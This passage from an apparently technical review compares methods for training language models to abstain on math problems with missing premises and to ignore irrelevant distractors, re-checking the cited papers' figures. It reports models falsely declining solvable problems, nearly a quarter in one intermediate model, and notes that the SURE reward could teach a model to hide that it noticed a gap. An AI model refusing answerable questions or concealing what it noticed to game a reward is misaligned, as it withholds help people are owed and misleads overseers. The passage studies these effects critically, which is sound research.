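| | same training, no verdict | 69.2% | 1.6% | 95.0% | 437 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% | 343 |

The verdict made a large difference for R1-Distill. For Qwen3, it raised abstention by only about three points over similar training without it, and it more than tripled false abstention. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the three-point difference could be due to chance.

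Training probably reduces accuracy on solvable problems more than the paper suggests. The paper describes a small loss, from 91.8% to 86.8% for R1-Distill and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3, but these figures seem to leave out the problems that the model declined. One intermediate version of Qwen3 answered 76.8% of the solvable problems and has a listed accuracy of 89.0%, which is impossible if declined problems count as failures. Counting them as failures lowers accuracy after training to about 80% for R1-Distill (92.4% answered × 86.8% accuracy) and about 88% for Qwen3, so the losses are about 12 and 9 points instead of 5 and 4.

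After only the imitation stage, that intermediate version declined to answer nearly a quarter of the solvable problems. Reinforcement learning, which penalized such refusals, removed most of them.

After Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they noticed a missing premise, so the detection-to-abstention gap almost disappeared. This is partly due to the format, since a model that stops after its verdict doesn't go on to produce an answer. The format doesn't guarantee that the model notices the problem, and Qwen3 still overlooked 27% of the missing premises.

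Training on missing premises doesn't necessarily weaken a model on hard mathematics. Gu and colleagues checked this with the simpler form of reinforcement learning, in which the model gives no verdict. With eight attempts at each of 450 olympiad-level problems, Qwen3 solved 86.4% before training and 86.9% after, while its average response shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800. They didn't report the same check for Judge-Then-Solve.

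### Penalizing what follows the discovery

Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward called SURE to discourage the text that a model writes after it has noticed a gap. A judge model reads the trace sentence by sentence and marks the first one that mentions missing information. If this is sentence *k* of *n*, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × *correct* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *correct* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the missing payphone rate in sentence 10 and finally abstains in sentence 40. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12 instead, it earns about 0.92.

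If the judge finds no mention of missing information, the formula applies no penalty, so a model that invents a rate without comment scores 0.5. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 10 and then invents a rate by sentence 40 scores only 0.125. Training could therefore teach a model not to mention the gap, or to mention it later. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for such a delay and didn't find it. Three of their four models mentioned the gap at about the same point as before, and the fourth mentioned it earlier.

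The paper compares SURE with a reward for correctness alone and with one that also subtracts points for every token beyond a set length. The token counts in the table are averages over the four models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
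| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Correctness and length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

SURE made traces 44% shorter on average. It also raised abstention, by 14.7% according to the paper's summary and 17.5 points according to its results section. Every model's prompt already included a warning that information might be missing, so this increase is in addition to any effect of the warning.

But the penalty for continuing may not cause the extra abstention. Rewarding correctness alone produced more abstention than SURE in three of the four models, though in one of them by only 0.2 points. SURE mainly saves tokens, with much less damage than a plain length penalty. It also requires a judge model to read every trace during training, which for one model raised the compute used from 302 to 356 GPU hours.

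Some of the paper's figures suggest a larger loss on answerable questions. Partway through training, three of the SURE models solved 92% to 95% of the solvable school math problems, but the paper lists the final versions at 72% to 76%. The models trained with the other two rewards end in a similar range, so either training with all three rewards lowered accuracy or the final figures come from a harder mix of questions. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

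### Stopping the trace from outside

Another approach interrupts the model's reasoning without changing the model. Liu and colleagues built an early-stopping method from their probes, which detect unanswerable questions from a model's activations. After each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the method ends the trace and adds an instruction to abstain and not to make unstated assumptions.

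Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, again with a prompt that already allowed abstention. The probe didn't help, as the model abstained correctly on 79.2% of the unanswerable questions with it and 79.4% without it, while SURE reached 83.4%. With the probe, the model also declined to answer 33.3% of the answerable questions.

Repeated checking makes false alarms likely. If a probe wrongly fires on 2% of segments, independently each time, then over 20 segments it will stop

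1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

of the traces on answerable questions. A stricter threshold would reduce this, but it would also let more unanswerable questions through. SURE's own false abstention rate in this test was 18.4%, far above the 3.2% that Li and Gu report for the same size of model. The two tests use different questions and prompts, and Tsvilodub and colleagues give no rate for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the 18.4% came from training.

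### Do shorter traces cause the improvement?

Nearly every successful remedy for missing premises also shortens the trace, but control experiments by Li and Gu suggest that long reasoning was not the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem with the first rate restored, so that the problem had an answer, and changed nothing else.

| Training problem | Tokens, unanswerable | Correct, unanswerable |
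|---|---|---|
| None | 4,524 | 47.0% |
| Payphone, first rate missing | 2,117 | 86.1% |
| Payphone, first rate restored | 2,067 | 45.8% |

Both versions cut the traces by more than half, but only the one with the missing rate made the model abstain more. Abstention can also rise without shorter traces. When Li and Gu trained the model on five short non-math puzzles, one at a time, it handled an average of 76.7% of unanswerable questions correctly, and its traces averaged 5,001 tokens, though a few that never ended may have inflated the average length. Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward for correctness alone is clearer evidence, because it raised abstention while shortening the traces by only 7%.

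For missing premises, this is evidence against claim (a), that the same model does worse when it reasons longer. Training changes how the model responds to a missing premise, and a shorter trace is often a by-product, because a model that abstains has less to write.

### When is the trade worth it?

More than half of the questions in Li and Gu's test were unanswerable. If most questions that people ask a model do have an answer, a small rise in false abstention affects many more of them. Suppose a remedy gains *G* points on unanswerable questions and loses *L* points on answerable ones, and both kinds of error are equally bad. It then pays off only if the share of unanswerable questions is above

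*L* / (*G* + *L*).

For Qwen3-4B, the two-sentence prompt gains 27.8 points on unanswerable questions and loses 0.3 on answerable ones, so it improves the overall score if just over 1% of questions are unanswerable. Training on the payphone problem gains 11.3 points over the prompt but loses 3.2, so it beats the prompt only if more than 22% of questions are unanswerable. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, Judge-Then-Solve gains 6.6 points over Gu and colleagues' prompt and loses about 4.4 if declined problems count as failures. In that case, it beats their prompt only if more than 40% of questions are unanswerable.

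The two errors are often not equally bad. Gu and colleagues are concerned with medical uses, where an answer based on an invented symptom could injure someone, while an unnecessary request for more information takes a little time. If an unsupported answer is five times as bad as a false abstention, the payphone training is better than the prompt once about 5% of questions are unanswerable. For a student with a page of ordinary homework, the prompt alone is probably the better choice.

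### Remedies for distractors

*Lost in the Noise* tests several remedies on NoisyBench, its collection of questions with long irrelevant texts. One is a prompt designed to help models find and reason over material in long inputs. Three others are systems that use Gemini 3 to improve the prompt or organize the input, but these systems helped little and sometimes discarded information that the task required.

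For training, they built a dataset called NoisyInstruct from questions on math, code, science, conversation and other subjects. Each question appears with or without a distractor, and with or without a hint that contains useful background but not the answer. The researchers used it in three ways:

- In fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate written answers and to reproduce the useful material.
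- In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, it earned points for correct answers in the right format.
- The third version added a reward called RARE, for Rationale-Aware Reward. The model had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its trace, and a judge model compared this with the known helpful text.

A model gets the same outcome reward whether it used the right passage, remembered the answer, or guessed it. RARE rewards the model for finding the passage.

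| Model | Distractor | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| | random chats | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| | hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| | random chats | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
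| | hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| | random chats | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| | hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

These scores are harmonic means over 11 datasets. The paper reports 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents and RARE, but the harmonic mean of the 11 results in that row is 44.7, so the gain over no remedy is 25% rather than 55%. More than half of RARE's advantage over the outcome reward in that row comes from one set of logic problems, on which the score doubled.

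The prompt helped all three models with hard negatives and hurt all three with random chats. Its effects were mostly small, as were those of the worked examples given to weaker models on GSM-NoOp. Fine-tuning lowered the score in eight of the nine settings. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites skills the model already had. Yang and colleagues had more success training models on problems with strong distractors, but their problems were all synthetic arithmetic.

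RARE had the best score in every row. It beat the outcome reward alone by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by no more than about 2 for Qwen3-30B. The largest reported gain, 306% for R1-Distill with hard negatives, is so high largely because the harmonic mean is sensitive to low scores, and the score on one dataset rose from 0.8 to 7.2. The ordinary mean rose by 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4.

The starting scores for Qwen3-4B are also inconsistent. In the main NoisyBench results, the untrained model scores 45.2 with random documents and 46.5 with random chats, about 10 points higher than its starting scores in the training experiment. Compared with those higher scores, RARE brought no improvement in either setting. R1-Distill's starting scores match across the two sets of results, so its gains are the most trustworthy.

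RARE seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. The trained models also did better on questions without distractors, which suggests that some of the improvement is general rather than specific to resisting irrelevant text. The main drawbacks are the preparation and computing it requires. Each training question needs helpful text, which here came from Gemini-2.5-Pro or the original dataset, and a large judge model has to grade every attempt.

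### What nobody has shown yet

All the models trained in these four studies have between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, and the effects changed with size even within that range. For the smallest Qwen3 model, training on one problem worked worse than a prompt. RARE improved the largest Qwen3 model by less than 3 points in every setting. Neither result is a good basis for predicting how the same training would affect a much larger model.

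None of the four studies tests its remedy on both defects, though a remedy for one could plausibly make the other worse. A model trained to look for missing information might treat the clause about five minutes on hold as ambiguous and respond with a question about whether the phone company charges for that time. RARE trains a model to treat the input as containing something helpful, so the model might mistake the price after the sixteenth minute for the missing first rate.

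Four versions of the payphone problem would be enough to check for this: the original, one with the clause about being on hold, one without the first rate, and one with both changes. If the remedy works, the model should give the correct cost for the first two and ask for the missing rate in the other two.
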